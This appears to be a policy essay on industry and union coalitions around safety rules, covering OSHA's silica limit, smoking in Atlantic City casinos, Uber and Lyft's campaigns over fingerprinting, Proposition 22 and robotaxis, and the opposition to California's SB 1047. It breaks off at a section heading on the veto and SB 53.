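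Silica is found in rock, sand, concrete and brick. Cutting or grinding these materials releases particles small enough to travel deep into the lungs, where they cause inflammation and scarring. The resulting disease, silicosis, gets worse over time and has no cure. The Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* (2017) mentions workers who got it from digging tunnels for underground nuclear tests in Alaska and Nevada. Silica also causes lung cancer, and more than two million American workers breathe in some of it, according to *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017), the D.C. Circuit's ruling on the 2016 limit.

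OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, set its first silica limits in 1971. They allowed an average of 100 micrograms per cubic metre of air over a working day in most industries and 250 in construction. The 2016 rule lowered both limits to 50. Employers must first try to control the dust, for example by wetting the material or fitting a vacuum to the tool, and may rely on respirators only for any dust that remains. The rule also restricts dry sweeping and entitles some workers to medical checks.

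OSHA estimated that exposure to silica at 100 micrograms throughout a 45-year career would kill 85 of every 1,000 workers through silicosis and other non-cancer lung diseases. At the new limit of 50 micrograms, it expected 44 deaths, still far above the one in 1,000 that the US Supreme Court has suggested is enough to count as a significant risk. The agency estimated that the rule would prevent 642 deaths and 918 cases of illness a year. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *OSHA Amends Existing Standards for Occupational Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica*, OSHA expected compliance to cost about 676,000 workplaces more than $1 billion a year in total. OSHA's parent department, the U.S. Department of Labor, estimated net benefits of about $7.7 billion a year.

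### How the rule took so long

The government's research institute for workplace health recommended a limit of 50 micrograms in 1974, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA releases long-awaited final rule on silica*. OSHA studied its 1971 limits in the 1990s and concluded that it needed a new rule. Because the rule would affect many small firms, OSHA had to consult a panel that hears from them before proposing it, which took about two months in late 2003. More than seven years passed before OSHA sent a draft to the White House office that reviews expensive regulations.

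That office normally has 90 days for a review. It received the silica draft in February 2011 and kept it until August 2013, about two and a half years. OSHA published the proposal that September, held about three weeks of hearings in March and April 2014, and issued the final rule on 25 March 2016. The lawsuits took another 21 months. By then contractors had been required to comply since September 2017, a deadline the Labor Department had extended by three months. Foundries and fracking companies had until June 2018 to meet most requirements, but fracking companies had until 2021 to install dust-control equipment.

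The old limits had lasted 45 years, the same length as the working life OSHA assumed in its risk calculation. OSHA estimated that each year of delay would lead to about 640 deaths, many of them decades later. Employers were not responsible for all of the delay, because the longest gaps came while the rule was inside the government, under presidents of both parties. Trade associations lobbied during those years, but the main coalition of contractors began its campaign only after OSHA had published its proposal.

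The House of Representatives also tried to stop the rule by adding a clause to a spending bill that would have barred OSHA from spending money on it, but the final bill left the clause out. ISHN's *OSHA issues final silica rule* quotes a prediction that Congress would try again.

### The contractors' coalition and its $5 billion estimate

The associations in the Construction Industry Safety Coalition covered most kinds of building work. ISHN's *Construction industry fears silica proposal cost* names members including the Associated General Contractors, the Associated Builders and Contractors, and groups for road builders and for wall and ceiling firms. The National Association of Home Builders was a founding member. Ed Brady, who testified to Congress on its behalf, said the coalition had 25 associations and that 85% of the businesses affected by the rule were in construction or related work.

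Its members differed in tone. Tom Skaggs of the Mechanical Contractors Association, many of whose members employ union labour, called the proposal "a good starting point", though he thought several of its provisions unnecessary or unworkable. The Associated Builders and Contractors, most of whose members are non-union, cited studies estimating that the proposal would cost as much as $1 billion to $2 billion a year.

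In March 2015 the coalition gave OSHA a report estimating that the proposal would cost construction $5 billion a year, while OSHA had estimated $511 million, according to ForConstructionPros' *OSHA Underestimated Cost of Silica Rule by $4.5 Billion a Year*. OSHA's presentation of its figures had made the burden look small. Fine Homebuilding's *Building Group Claims Cost of Silica Rule Vastly Understated* (2015) reported that OSHA put the average cost at $1,242 a year per workplace, and at less than $550 for firms with fewer than 20 employees.

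The two estimates differ partly because the coalition included costs to contractors' suppliers, assuming that contractors would pay more for their materials (Concrete Products, 2015). But these costs account for only about a fifth of the $5 billion. Pro Builder's *Report Says OSHA Underestimated Cost of Silica Rule* gives the coalition's estimate of direct spending by the construction industry as $3.9 billion a year, still more than seven times OSHA's figure. The coalition attributed the rest of the gap to errors and omissions by OSHA, which it believed did not understand construction.

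The coalition had an obvious interest in a high cost estimate, and OSHA had some interest in a low one. The dispute matters less than it seems, because the rule's benefits would probably exceed its costs even if OSHA's cost estimate was far too low. If the true cost were $4.5 billion a year higher than OSHA thought, its estimate of the net benefits would fall from $7.7 billion to about $3.2 billion. This comparison is rough, since the coalition was costing the 2013 proposal and OSHA changed the rule before issuing it. The law also doesn't require OSHA to show that the benefits exceed the costs. It tells the agency to protect workers from serious harm "to the extent feasible", so the coalition had to argue that contractors could not comply or could not afford to.

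### The unions' evidence and the 2017 ruling

The building trades were well placed to answer that argument because their members used the tools. The research centre of their federation, NABTU, had studied how to reduce dust with water and vacuum attachments. At the 2014 hearings, union members described the dust on building sites and equipment that could control it. A contractor's claim that a method will not work on a real site is harder to believe after a bricklayer has described using it.

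After OSHA issued the rule, both sides went to court. The US Chamber of Commerce joined on the industry's side in June 2016, along with the chambers of North Dakota and Oklahoma, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brick Industry Association v. Department of Labor*. The Industry Petitioners' joint brief (2017) lists NABTU, the AFL-CIO, the steelworkers and the United Auto Workers among the parties that joined the case in OSHA's defence.

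Much of the industry's case was about science. Its lawyers argued that there was a safe level of exposure and that it was higher than 50 micrograms. OSHA pointed to studies that found a risk of lung cancer at 36 and 10 micrograms. It discounted the industry's studies because they involved particles that, unlike silica, don't react with the body. The industry also criticized a study of lung disease deaths because the researchers knew the smoking habits of only half the workers. OSHA acknowledged that fuller data would have been better but defended the study's methods.

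The D.C. Circuit rejected all of the industry's challenges in December 2017. The judges asked only whether OSHA had reasonable evidence and had explained its choices, and they stressed that they were not choosing between rival scientists. The ruling therefore shows that the agency's reasoning could withstand a well-funded attack, but it doesn't prove that every estimate was right.

The unions had two complaints of their own. The first was that the rule gives construction workers medical checks only if they must wear a respirator for at least 30 days a year for the same employer. Construction workers often change employers, so someone who wore a respirator for 25 days with each of three contractors would not qualify. The court left this provision in place. The unions also wanted the rule to protect the pay and jobs of workers whose doctors advise them to stay away from silica. OSHA's earlier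 rule on lead had included such protection, and the unions wanted it here because workers who expect to lose wages have good reason to avoid the doctor. The court found that OSHA had not adequately explained why it left this protection out and told the agency to reconsider.

The unions may also have had a commercial reason to support the rule. Unionised contractors were probably more likely to be paying for dust control already, which would have put them at a disadvantage against contractors that were not. A national rule would make those competitors pay too. But the unions' arguments about medical checks and lost wages would have done little to help unionised contractors compete, which suggests that the unions cared mainly about their members' health.

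### Smoking in Atlantic City's casinos

New Jersey banned smoking in nearly all indoor workplaces in 2006 but exempted casino gaming floors. Joe Vitale, a senator who worked on the law, said at the time that there were not enough votes to include them. The UAW's *Appellants' Brief and Appendix in Support of Appeal* (2024) quotes this remark as evidence that legislators had given in to the industry. Atlantic City, where the state's nine casinos are, then limited smoking to a quarter of the gaming floor. In October 2008 the city banned smoking wherever employees worked, but it reversed the decision about a month later out of concern for the casinos' business. The state stopped all casino smoking during the Covid-19 pandemic. When smoking returned in July 2021, dealers and other workers formed Casino Employees Against Smoking Effects (CEASE) to campaign for a permanent ban.

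The city's largest casino union, Local 54 of Unite Here, wanted to keep the exemption. Local 54 mainly represents workers outside gambling, such as housekeepers, bellmen, and food and drink staff. *New Jersey Supreme Court Rejects Emergency Request to Halt Casino Smoking* (2024) reports that bills to end the exemption had gained enough co-sponsors to pass. Democratic leaders in the legislature held up the votes after Local 54 and the casinos warned of thousands of layoffs. The union's opposition may well have mattered more to these leaders than the casinos'. Governor Phil Murphy was willing to sign a ban, but the delay in the legislature was enough to keep the exemption in place.

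Some opponents of the casino smoking ban argued for delay rather than defending smoking on principle. Christina Renna, head of southern New Jersey's chamber of commerce, told a Senate committee that a ban was inevitable and "probably the right thing to do", but that the casinos needed to recover from the pandemic first (NJ Spotlight News' *Lawmakers hear arguments over smoking ban in NJ casinos*). This sounds more reasonable than outright opposition, but without a date for the ban to begin, it protects the casinos' exemption just as well.

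In April 2024 the UAW, which represents dealers at three of the casinos, and CEASE sued the state. They argued that the exemption violated the state constitution by denying casino workers a protection that nearly everyone else had. The casinos' association and Local 54 asked to join the case on the state's side, as did local unions of carpenters, painters, operating engineers and Teamsters, and the area's building trades council. Some of the construction unions opposing the UAW over smoke belonged to the national federation that had defended the silica rule alongside it.

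### How many jobs would a ban cost?

Local 54 told the court that a third of its 10,000 members, or more than 3,300 people, could lose their jobs, according to CBS News' *New Jersey and union ask judge to dismiss anti-smoking lawsuit*. Spectrum, the casinos' consultants, had forecast in 2021 that a smoking ban would eliminate between 1,021 and 2,512 jobs, far fewer than the union claimed, even though the union's side was relying on that study. Donna DeCaprio, the union's president, spoke of several casinos closing and 25,000 jobs at risk (NJ Spotlight News' *Workers group continues fight for smoking ban in Atlantic City casinos*).

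Spectrum predicted that a smoking ban would reduce casino revenue by between 4.2% and 10.9%. The forecast depends on the assumptions that a ban would cut smokers' share of casino customers from 21% to 13%, their share of New Jersey residents, and that a smoker was worth 25% to 50% more to a casino than another customer. It also includes a small allowance for new non-smoking customers. As evidence, Spectrum pointed to falls in casino revenue after smoking bans in Delaware, Illinois and Louisiana.

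Another consultancy, C3, disputed this in 2022. It noted that the Illinois ban had coincided with a severe recession, and Delaware's with the opening of a large rival casino in Atlantic City. Machines in smoking areas do earn more, but C3 argued that casinos put their non-smoking areas in worse places, so many non-smokers play among the smokers. C3 also found that many casinos had banned smoking since the pandemic without losing revenue. These are good objections to Spectrum's method, but they don't show what would happen in Atlantic City, whose customers can drive to Pennsylvania casinos that still allow smoking.

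The trial judge dismissed the lawsuit in August 2024 without hearing witnesses on either study. In January 2026 the New Jersey Appellate Division revived it in *UAW, Region 9 of the UAW v. New Jersey Governor Philip Murphy* (2026). The court upheld the refusal to order a halt to smoking while the case continued, and declined to recognise a new constitutional right to safety. But it held that the judge had been wrong to accept the forecast of heavy losses at face value, and ordered the lower court to examine the evidence and weigh the workers' interests against the state's.

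The UAW and CEASE then asked the state's Supreme Court to take up the constitutional questions. According to CEASE's *Casino Workers Urge Newly Confirmed New Jersey Attorney General to Drop Opposition*, the state and the casinos tried to delay the hearing on the economic evidence. In April, Murphy's successor, Mikie Sherrill, was leaving the matter to the legislature, where the bill was stuck in committee (WHYY's *N.J. casino workers rally against smoking in casinos* (2026)). O'Connor (2026) reported in *Smoke-Free Group* that the bills were still stalled at the end of August and customers were still smoking on the casino floor.

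By then Atlantic City faced a larger threat to jobs. WHYY's *Thousands of jobs at risk* (2026) describes a forecast that competition from new casinos in New York could eliminate 5,100 jobs in the city over a decade, about twice Spectrum's highest estimate for a smoking ban. Local 54 can use the forecast to argue that the casinos couldn't withstand further losses, while CEASE points out that the New York casinos will be smoke-free and that Atlantic City should offer customers cleaner air too.

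### Why the unions disagreed

CEASE has accused Local 54 of close ties to tobacco companies, in its *No Other Worker is as Directly Affected as Us* (2024) and elsewhere. The accusation comes from the other side of a bitter lawsuit, and Local 54's fear for its members' jobs is enough to explain its position. The UAW was angry enough to announce that it would leave the state AFL-CIO. Its regional director, Daniel Vicente, told WHYY that the federation had undermined the union's efforts to protect members' health.

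The simplest explanation of the split is that dealers stand beside smokers all day and housekeepers do not. A union is more likely to back a safety rule when its own members suffer the harm. The silica case and the flight attendants' support for a smoking ban on aircraft both fit this pattern. But some of Local 54's members serve food and drink, and CEASE's *One of the Fundamental Purposes of a Union is to Advocate* says that many of them have joined its campaign. Local 54's leaders still put the risk to jobs first, even though some members wanted cleaner air.

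Construction unions faced less of a conflict over silica. Buildings have to go up where the customer wants them, and every contractor bidding for the work must meet the same federal limit. Higher costs might mean somewhat fewer buildings, but the work could not easily move to a place with weaker rules, whereas gamblers can. In Atlantic City, the same trades stood to gain from building and maintaining casinos, while mostly other people had to breathe the smoke. Their present alliance with AI companies over data centres is also based on construction jobs.

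The hearing that the appeals court ordered could test Local 54's reasoning. If the judge finds that a ban would eliminate few jobs, the union will have to find another reason to defend the exemption or stop defending it.

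## Ride-hailing companies and their own drivers

Atlantic City's casino union had its own officers and members' dues when it sided with the casinos. Uber and Lyft have turned to their drivers, who are much less independent of the companies. Both companies treat drivers as independent contractors, who use their own cars and choose their own hours but generally have no right to a minimum wage, sick pay or union bargaining. The companies can message every driver at once through the app, and they can end a driver's work for them by removing that driver from it.

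The rules in dispute have varied. Austin, Texas, wanted stricter criminal record checks to protect passengers. California's Proposition 22 concerned employment law rather than safety, but it is a well-documented example of technology companies mobilising contractors who depend on them. The latest disputes are over driverless cars, which could put the drivers out of work.

### Fingerprint checks in Austin

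In December 2015 Austin's city council told ride-hailing companies to check drivers' criminal records by fingerprint, which the city's taxi companies already had to do, according to The Texas Tribune (2016). Uber and Lyft searched for records by name and considered fingerprinting burdensome and unnecessary, while city officials saw it as an extra layer of security, according to the TV station WTSP. An article on the legal site JD Supra gives the companies' case in more detail. Fingerprint checks can take weeks and cost more, and the official databases have missing and mistaken entries, so a check may reject a harmless applicant or clear a dangerous one. The delay was a problem for companies that needed new drivers quickly. The point about faulty records is weaker, because name searches also depend on imperfect records and an applicant can give a false name.

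The companies first argued their case at council meetings. After they lost there, a campaign group they funded, Ridesharing Works for Austin, collected 65,000 signatures in three weeks for a weaker ordinance. The petition forced the council to either adopt that ordinance or hold an election, and the council chose an election in May 2016.

Ridesharing Works spent $8.6 million and the main opposing group about $125,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber and Lyft to leave Austin. Why do they oppose fingerprinting?* The previous record for a campaign in Austin was $1.2 million. At a typical price of $40 a check, the companies' money would have paid to fingerprint 215,000 drivers, more than Uber had in the country the year before. So the cost of checks in one city cannot explain the spending. Fortune (2016) reported that other cities were considering similar rules, and the companies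 probably wanted to discourage them.

Drivers had their own reason to want the companies' ballot measure to pass, because Uber and Lyft had said they would leave Austin if it failed. Voters rejected it by 56% to 44%, on a turnout of about 17%, according to the Austin Monitor's *Prop 1 ride-hailing measure is soundly defeated* (2016). Both companies then left, and their drivers lost access to the apps.

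The companies got what they wanted from the state a year later, after their spending had failed to prevent a defeat in Austin. In May 2017 Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 100, which made the regulation of ride-hailing "an exclusive power and function of this state" (quoted in Courthouse News). The law requires yearly criminal record checks but not fingerprints, and charges each company $5,000 a year for a permit (Next City). Uber and Lyft drivers attended the signing (San Antonio Report (2017)), and both companies planned to resume service in Austin the same day. The law pre-empted local rules, and supporters of a moratorium on states' AI laws have since sought pre-emption from Congress.

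### Proposition 22

California's AB5 law required ride-hailing and delivery companies to treat their drivers as employees. In October 2020 an appeals court ordered Uber and Lyft to comply within 30 days of the appeal process ending. The companies had already put Proposition 22 on the November ballot to exempt themselves. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart and others raised $203 million for it, according to Capital & Main, a news site that receives union funding. That made it the most expensive ballot measure in the state's history. The unions and other labour groups opposing it had contributed more than $15 million by October, according to The Truth About Cars' *Uber Drivers Sue, Claim Company Pressured Them to Support Prop 22* (2020).

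The companies ran much of their campaign through their apps. Uber told its drivers that "Prop 22 is progress" and warned them what would happen if the measure failed. It also asked them to submit statements and videos supporting the measure, according to a complaint that drivers filed and Law360 published. Drivers cannot easily avoid such messages because they get ride requests through the same app. Hector Castellanos, one of the drivers who sued, said that Uber kept asking drivers whether they supported the measure and made them feel they had to say "yes" (Legal Aid at Work's *California Class Action Alleges that Uber is Illegally Coercing Drivers*).

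Uber called the lawsuit absurd and told Salon (2020) that the "vast majority" of its drivers supported Proposition 22, citing a survey from that May and June. Many drivers may well have preferred to remain contractors, because they valued choosing their hours or feared that companies would hire fewer drivers if they had to make them employees. But if other drivers felt the pressure that Castellanos described, a survey by Uber would overstate drivers' support.

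The judge refused to stop the messages before the election. TechYes (2020) reported that he found no evidence that Uber had punished any driver for failing to support the measure, and thought an order would violate the company's freedom of speech. The drivers also faced a legal difficulty because they relied on a California law that stops employers from using the threat of dismissal to influence employees' politics, and Uber denied that they were employees.

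Proposition 22 passed by a wide margin. Drivers gained guaranteed earnings of at least 120% of the local minimum wage for time spent on trips, a payment per mile, accident insurance and, for those who drove enough hours, money towards health insurance. They lost employee protections, including sick pay and a minimum wage for waiting time. Suppose the minimum wage is $15 and a driver spends 40 hours on the app, 25 of them on trips. The guarantee comes to $450 before the mileage payment. An employee would be owed at least $600 if all 40 hours counted as work.

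The Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and several drivers challenged Proposition 22 in court. An Alameda County judge ruled against the measure in August 2021, as the law firm Snell & Wilmer reported, but an appeals court reversed most of that decision in 2023. The California Supreme Court upheld the measure in July 2024.

Proposition 22 also entitled drivers to appeal if a company removed them from its app. In April 2026 Rideshare Drivers United, a group that counts about 20,000 members in California, sued Uber, alleging that it had failed to create an appeals system, according to CalMatters (2026). The group argues that Uber should therefore lose the right to treat its drivers as contractors.

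### Dependence and fear

The drivers' lawsuit left open how much pressure such messages put on people, but Hertel-Fernandez's research on employers gives a better idea. In the 2015 survey, employers had contacted 11% of workers only about registering and voting, and 13% about particular issues or candidates, according to The American Prospect. About 7% of all workers, or 28% of those contacted, reported messages that made them uncomfortable or threatened consequences such as job losses or shorter hours. Hertel-Fernandez stresses in the Scholars Strategy Network's *When Bosses Recruit Employees into Politics* that most of those contacted did not feel intimidated.

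In extracts from a book on the subject, Hertel-Fernandez reports that lower-income workers were substantially more likely to fear political coercion or to describe retaliation. *American Employers as Political Machines* (2017) combines surveys of companies and workers, and finds that employers' requests increased reported political activity around the 2014 election about as much as requests from unions and parties did. Requests worked best when employers warned of job losses. These results rely on workers' own accounts, and people often exaggerate their political activity. But they fit the explanation in Hertel-Fernandez's *Office Politics* that workers with less bargaining power are more likely to do what managers ask.

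Drivers differ in how vulnerable they are to pressure from a ride-hailing company. A student who drives five hours a week can ignore Uber's messages, and many drivers work for more than one app. Someone who lives on the income is in a weaker position than most employees, because they have no notice period and perhaps no manager to complain to. A company's warning that drivers will lose work under a new rule can be honest. But the company decides how to respond to the rule, so it can partly make the warning come true, as Uber and Lyft did by leaving Austin.

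### The Independent Drivers Guild

In May 2016, Uber agreed with the Machinists, a union that had also sat on the tobacco industry's committee, to create the Independent Drivers Guild for its drivers in New York. The Guild could take up the cases of drivers whom Uber had wrongly removed, and negotiate for benefits such as disability insurance and roadside assistance (Fortune (2016)). In return, the Machinists promised not to organise strikes or unionise drivers for five years. They also agreed to campaign with Uber for changes to the industry's taxes and not to press regulators to make drivers employees, according to a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News.

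Uber also gave the Guild money. Neither side would disclose the amount or release the agreement, even to drivers, according to *Putting the Con in the Gig Economy*, a hostile article in Labor Notes, a magazine for union activists. Bhairavi Desai, who led the rival New York Taxi Workers Alliance, told LaborPress that the deal was "capitulation", because the Machinists had given up on the question of drivers' employment status. That concession was the most valuable one to Uber, because its business depended on drivers being contractors.

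The Guild's defenders argue that drivers could not simply form an ordinary union. Federal law gives contractors no right to bargain collectively and no protection if they strike, as the Aspen Institute's *How the Independent Drivers Guild is helping drivers in New York* points out. Uber's adviser David Plouffe, in *David Plouffe remarks on creation of Independent Drivers Guild*, promised drivers new protections at no cost to themselves. According to HR Dive, the Guild persuaded New York's taxi regulator to act on tipping through Uber's app, which could be worth millions of dollars to drivers.

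The tipping campaign suggests that the Guild could make demands about pay despite taking Uber's money. But the agreement kept its parent union, the Machinists, from making the demand that would have cost Uber most. Because of the secrecy, drivers also could not judge whether the Machinists had got a good deal.

### The 2025 bargain in California

Five years after Proposition 22, SEIU made a deal with Uber and Lyft. SEIU sponsored AB 1340, a bill to let ride-hailing drivers form a union and bargain while remaining contractors. Uber and Lyft sponsored SB 371, which cut the insurance they had to carry for accidents caused by uninsured or underinsured drivers. In August 2025 both companies dropped their opposition to the union bill in exchange for the insurance bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Lyft Drop Opposition to California Driver Union Bill* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom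 signed both bills.

The Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced a cut in the insurance requirement from $1 million to $60,000 per person and $300,000 per accident. It called the old requirement burdensome and said passengers were paying for it through their fares. But a passenger with $200,000 of injuries from a crash caused by an uninsured driver could now receive far less than full compensation. Ride-hailing drivers can be hurt in the same crashes, so the union traded away some protection for its future members as well as for the public.

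SEIU gained a relatively easy route to recognition. A union needed support from 10% of a company's active drivers to get contact details for the rest, and from 30% to become the statewide representative if no rival also reached 30%, according to the law firm Proskauer (2025). The California Gig Workers Union, which SEIU supports, passed the 30% threshold in August 2026, and the state certified it on 9 September. The union wants health insurance, help with fuel prices and clearer information about pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California clears the way for Uber and Lyft driver union* (2026). SEIU estimates that there are about 350,000 drivers, while the governor's office has said a quarter of a million and some news reports have said 800,000.

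At least one drivers' group doubts that the new right is worth much. Rideshare Drivers United's *RECOGNITION UNDER AB 1340 IS ONE STEP* (2026) argues that bargaining alone will not win better conditions from companies that control the work through secret algorithms. Drivers are also still contractors, a status the companies had spent $203 million to protect.

### Driverless cars

Passengers who open Uber's app in Austin, Atlanta or Phoenix may now get a car with no driver. Uber sold its own self-driving unit in 2020 but has since put more than $10 billion into vehicles and stakes in other companies, according to *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026), which draws on *Financial Times* reporting. Uber's policy paper *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026) admits that many drivers could have less work in the long run, and estimates that one driverless car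 in California does the work of about four drivers.

The paper adds that drivers' hourly earnings fell last year in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where they compete with separate driverless services, but held steady where Uber's app also offers driverless rides. Uber has an obvious interest in that comparison, because its main rival, Waymo, runs its own app in California. Drivers in Atlanta, one of the cities where Uber reports steady earnings, have complained of falling income. Their union has only anecdotes and screenshots to support this, and higher fuel and insurance costs may be partly responsible, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026). The drivers' policy ideas include limits on the number of driverless cars and more public data about them.

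Teamsters California, part of a union whose members include many professional drivers, polled the state's residents in 2025 and found that more than 80% worried about the effect of AI and automation on jobs. In February 2026, after a Waymo car hit a child near a school, the union asked regulators to suspend the company's licence indefinitely. It was also seeking a law that would require a human operator in every autonomous delivery vehicle (Los Angeles Times' *California's Teamsters call for Waymo ban* (2026)).

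In August the Teamsters sued California's motor vehicle department for lifting its ban on heavy driverless trucks. They argue that the department skipped an economic study that state law requires when a rule's effects exceed $50 million in a year. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, replied in the Los Angeles Times that the department had spent more than a year on proposals, hearings and revisions (*California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says*, 2026). The union's objection is procedural, like those that companies often raise against safety rules.

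Labour groups also supported a narrower California law, SB 1246, which Newsom signed in September. According to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), the law regulates the staff who drive autonomous cars remotely and lets authorities penalise companies whose cars block emergency services. Most of the law doesn't take effect until July 2028.

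Elsewhere, unions have kept driverless services out altogether. The Massachusetts governor dropped a proposal to legalise them after officials met labour leaders, including some from a new union of more than 70,000 app drivers (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). In Washington, D.C., the Teamsters, SEIU's Local 32BJ and a transit workers' union opposed a bill to allow driverless taxis. Its sponsor added a limit of 800 cars and a right for Uber and Lyft drivers to bargain, but the bill still failed in November on a 3–3 committee vote (Ibrahim, *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*). Bargaining rights had helped to settle the dispute in California, but they do little for drivers who lose their jobs.

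These unions have a weaker argument on safety than on jobs. Ibrahim cites research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The unions have a stronger case on emergencies, since federal regulators have found a clear pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of police, firefighters and ambulances. But keeping the cars off the road probably leads to more injuries overall.

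Uber has joined the unions in some of these fights. It wants laws that require any driverless taxi service to offer human drivers on the same platform. According to eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules*, an Uber lobbyist in New Jersey circulated wording that would require humans to provide 85% of rides for three years, though it is not part of the pending bill. Such a law would protect some drivers' work for a time and could prevent Waymo from running its own app without human drivers. Uber's position is closer to Yandle's original bootleggers and Baptists than the tobacco campaigns were, because Uber is supporting a restriction that would hold back a competitor.

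Manny Pastreich, the president of the union 32BJ, acknowledged that pressure from Uber and labour had helped to slow driverless cars, but he is not counting on Uber's support to last. Union officials point out that Uber does not defend human drivers in more than 20 other states, including California and Texas, according to Ekonomim's *Uber ve taksi şirketleri Waymo'ya karşı savaş başlattı!*, a Turkish summary of the *Financial Times* report.

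## Trade associations and start-ups against state AI safety bills

AI developers have no workforce like Uber's drivers to mobilise, so when states proposed the first developer safety rules, most of the organised opposition came from trade associations and groups speaking for start-ups. They fought three bills in particular. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a weaker successor, SB 53, a year later. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Several unions supported the bills.

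### What SB 1047 asked of developers

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to cover the few companies that train the largest models. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer had to be able to shut a model down, protect it from theft and write a safety protocol before starting to train it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

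The bill also required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

Legislators had already softened the bill by then. An earlier draft, included in a June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have created a state division to oversee developers and required executives to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The final bill had neither provision. It also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. The duty to shut models down now covered only copies under the developer's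 control, which mattered for open models, which anyone can download and modify. However, the final bill was stricter on outside audits, requiring them to start before the draft's date of 2028.

### The coalition against SB 1047

The California Chamber of Commerce, which collects dues from businesses of all kinds, led the largest group of opponents. The committee's June list includes technology associations as well as land title companies, fuel retailers and the Flasher Barricade Association, a trade group for firms that supply barriers for roadworks. None of the firms outside the technology industry was likely to train a large AI model. They may have worried about the AI products they buy, or joined because they usually support the chamber, which opposes many regulations. The long list made one industry's objections look like those of business in general.

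On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent Newsom a veto request signed by fourteen organisations. They included TechNet, the National Venture Capital Association and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, according to CBS News' *Tech group battling Florida's social media laws*. Chamber of Progress, another association funded by technology companies, organised a separate letter with seven other groups. According to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, the letter's central claim was that the harms were "theoretical" while the damage to California's economy would be "all too real".

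The most serious argument in the veto request was that developers would be liable for what other people do with their models. For example, a third party might train a model further on data about biological weapons, and the original developer would be held responsible for the result. The chamber compared this to requiring engine designers to guarantee that nobody will ever build a dangerous car around their engine.

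This overstated the bill, which required reasonable care rather than a guarantee and excluded harms to which the model had not materially contributed. Anyone who modified a model extensively enough would become a developer with duties of their own. But the chamber had a point about smaller modifications. Someone can strip the safeguards from an open model at little cost, and its developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. The chamber asked whether releasing such a model could ever count as reasonable if the developer couldn't rule out misuse. The bill left that to the courts, and a cautious company might well have kept its model closed.

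The chamber also objected to separate state rules on a problem it considered national or global. At the time, this was mostly a warning about the future, because the federal measures it cited were draft guidance and voluntary commitments. The objection has become stronger as more states have passed laws with different deadlines and audit requirements, though it would be stronger if Congress had passed a standard for the states to follow.

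### What a $5 million start-up would have faced

The chamber warned legislators in its August *Floor Alert* (2024) that SB 1047's effects would "flow downstream" to start-ups and small businesses. Suppose a start-up spends $5 million on computing power to fine-tune a large model (train it further on new data) for processing insurance claims. The bill would have treated the start-up as a developer only if it exceeded both the computing and cost thresholds for one type of model.

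| | Threshold for a new model | Threshold for a fine-tuned model | The start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (operations) | More than 10²⁶ | At least 3 × 10²⁵ | About 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Cost of that computing power | More than $100 million | More than $10 million | $5 million |

The start-up's computing figure is an estimate based on the thresholds for a new model, which imply a price of $1 per 10¹⁸ operations. At that price, $5 million buys 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of the computing threshold for a fine-tuned model. If computing power became ten times cheaper, the start-up would pass that threshold but still spend only half of the $10 million spending threshold. A state agency could have changed the computing thresholds from 2027, but the bill allowed the dollar amounts to change only with inflation.

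The bill would therefore not have required the start-up to write a safety protocol, hire an auditor, build a shutdown mechanism or report incidents. Its cloud provider would not have had to check the start-up's identity either, because those checks applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi reached the same conclusion about firms below the thresholds, except for some whistleblower protections.

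The bill could still have affected the start-up through its supplier, the company that trained the original model. The supplier would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor certain modified copies caused a critical harm, so it might have restricted fine-tuning, delayed a release or stopped offering the model for download. If the start-up's version ran on the supplier's computers, an emergency shutdown could have taken it offline. The supplier might also have raised its prices, but it could not have passed its liability under the bill to the start-up by contract.

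Any price rise would probably have been small. If a hypothetical supplier with $1 billion in annual sales spent $10 million a year on compliance, it could recover the whole cost by charging 1% more. A start-up that paid the supplier $1 million a year would then pay an extra $10,000. Losing access to an open model would be more serious, because the start-up might have to rebuild its product around another one.

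It is hard to say how closely suppliers would have supervised modified copies, partly because the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excludes a copy fine-tuned for $5 million, though the bill separately covered copies combined with other software. The legislature probably did not intend this gap.

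The claim that SB 1047 would burden small firms was therefore wrong about direct duties, and speculative but reasonable about access to models. Chamber of Progress argued that an earlier draft's favourable treatment of models built on existing ones would disadvantage newcomers who trained their own. But a newcomer could spend up to $100 million on training before the bill applied, and few companies that spend more are small.

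### The veto and SB 53

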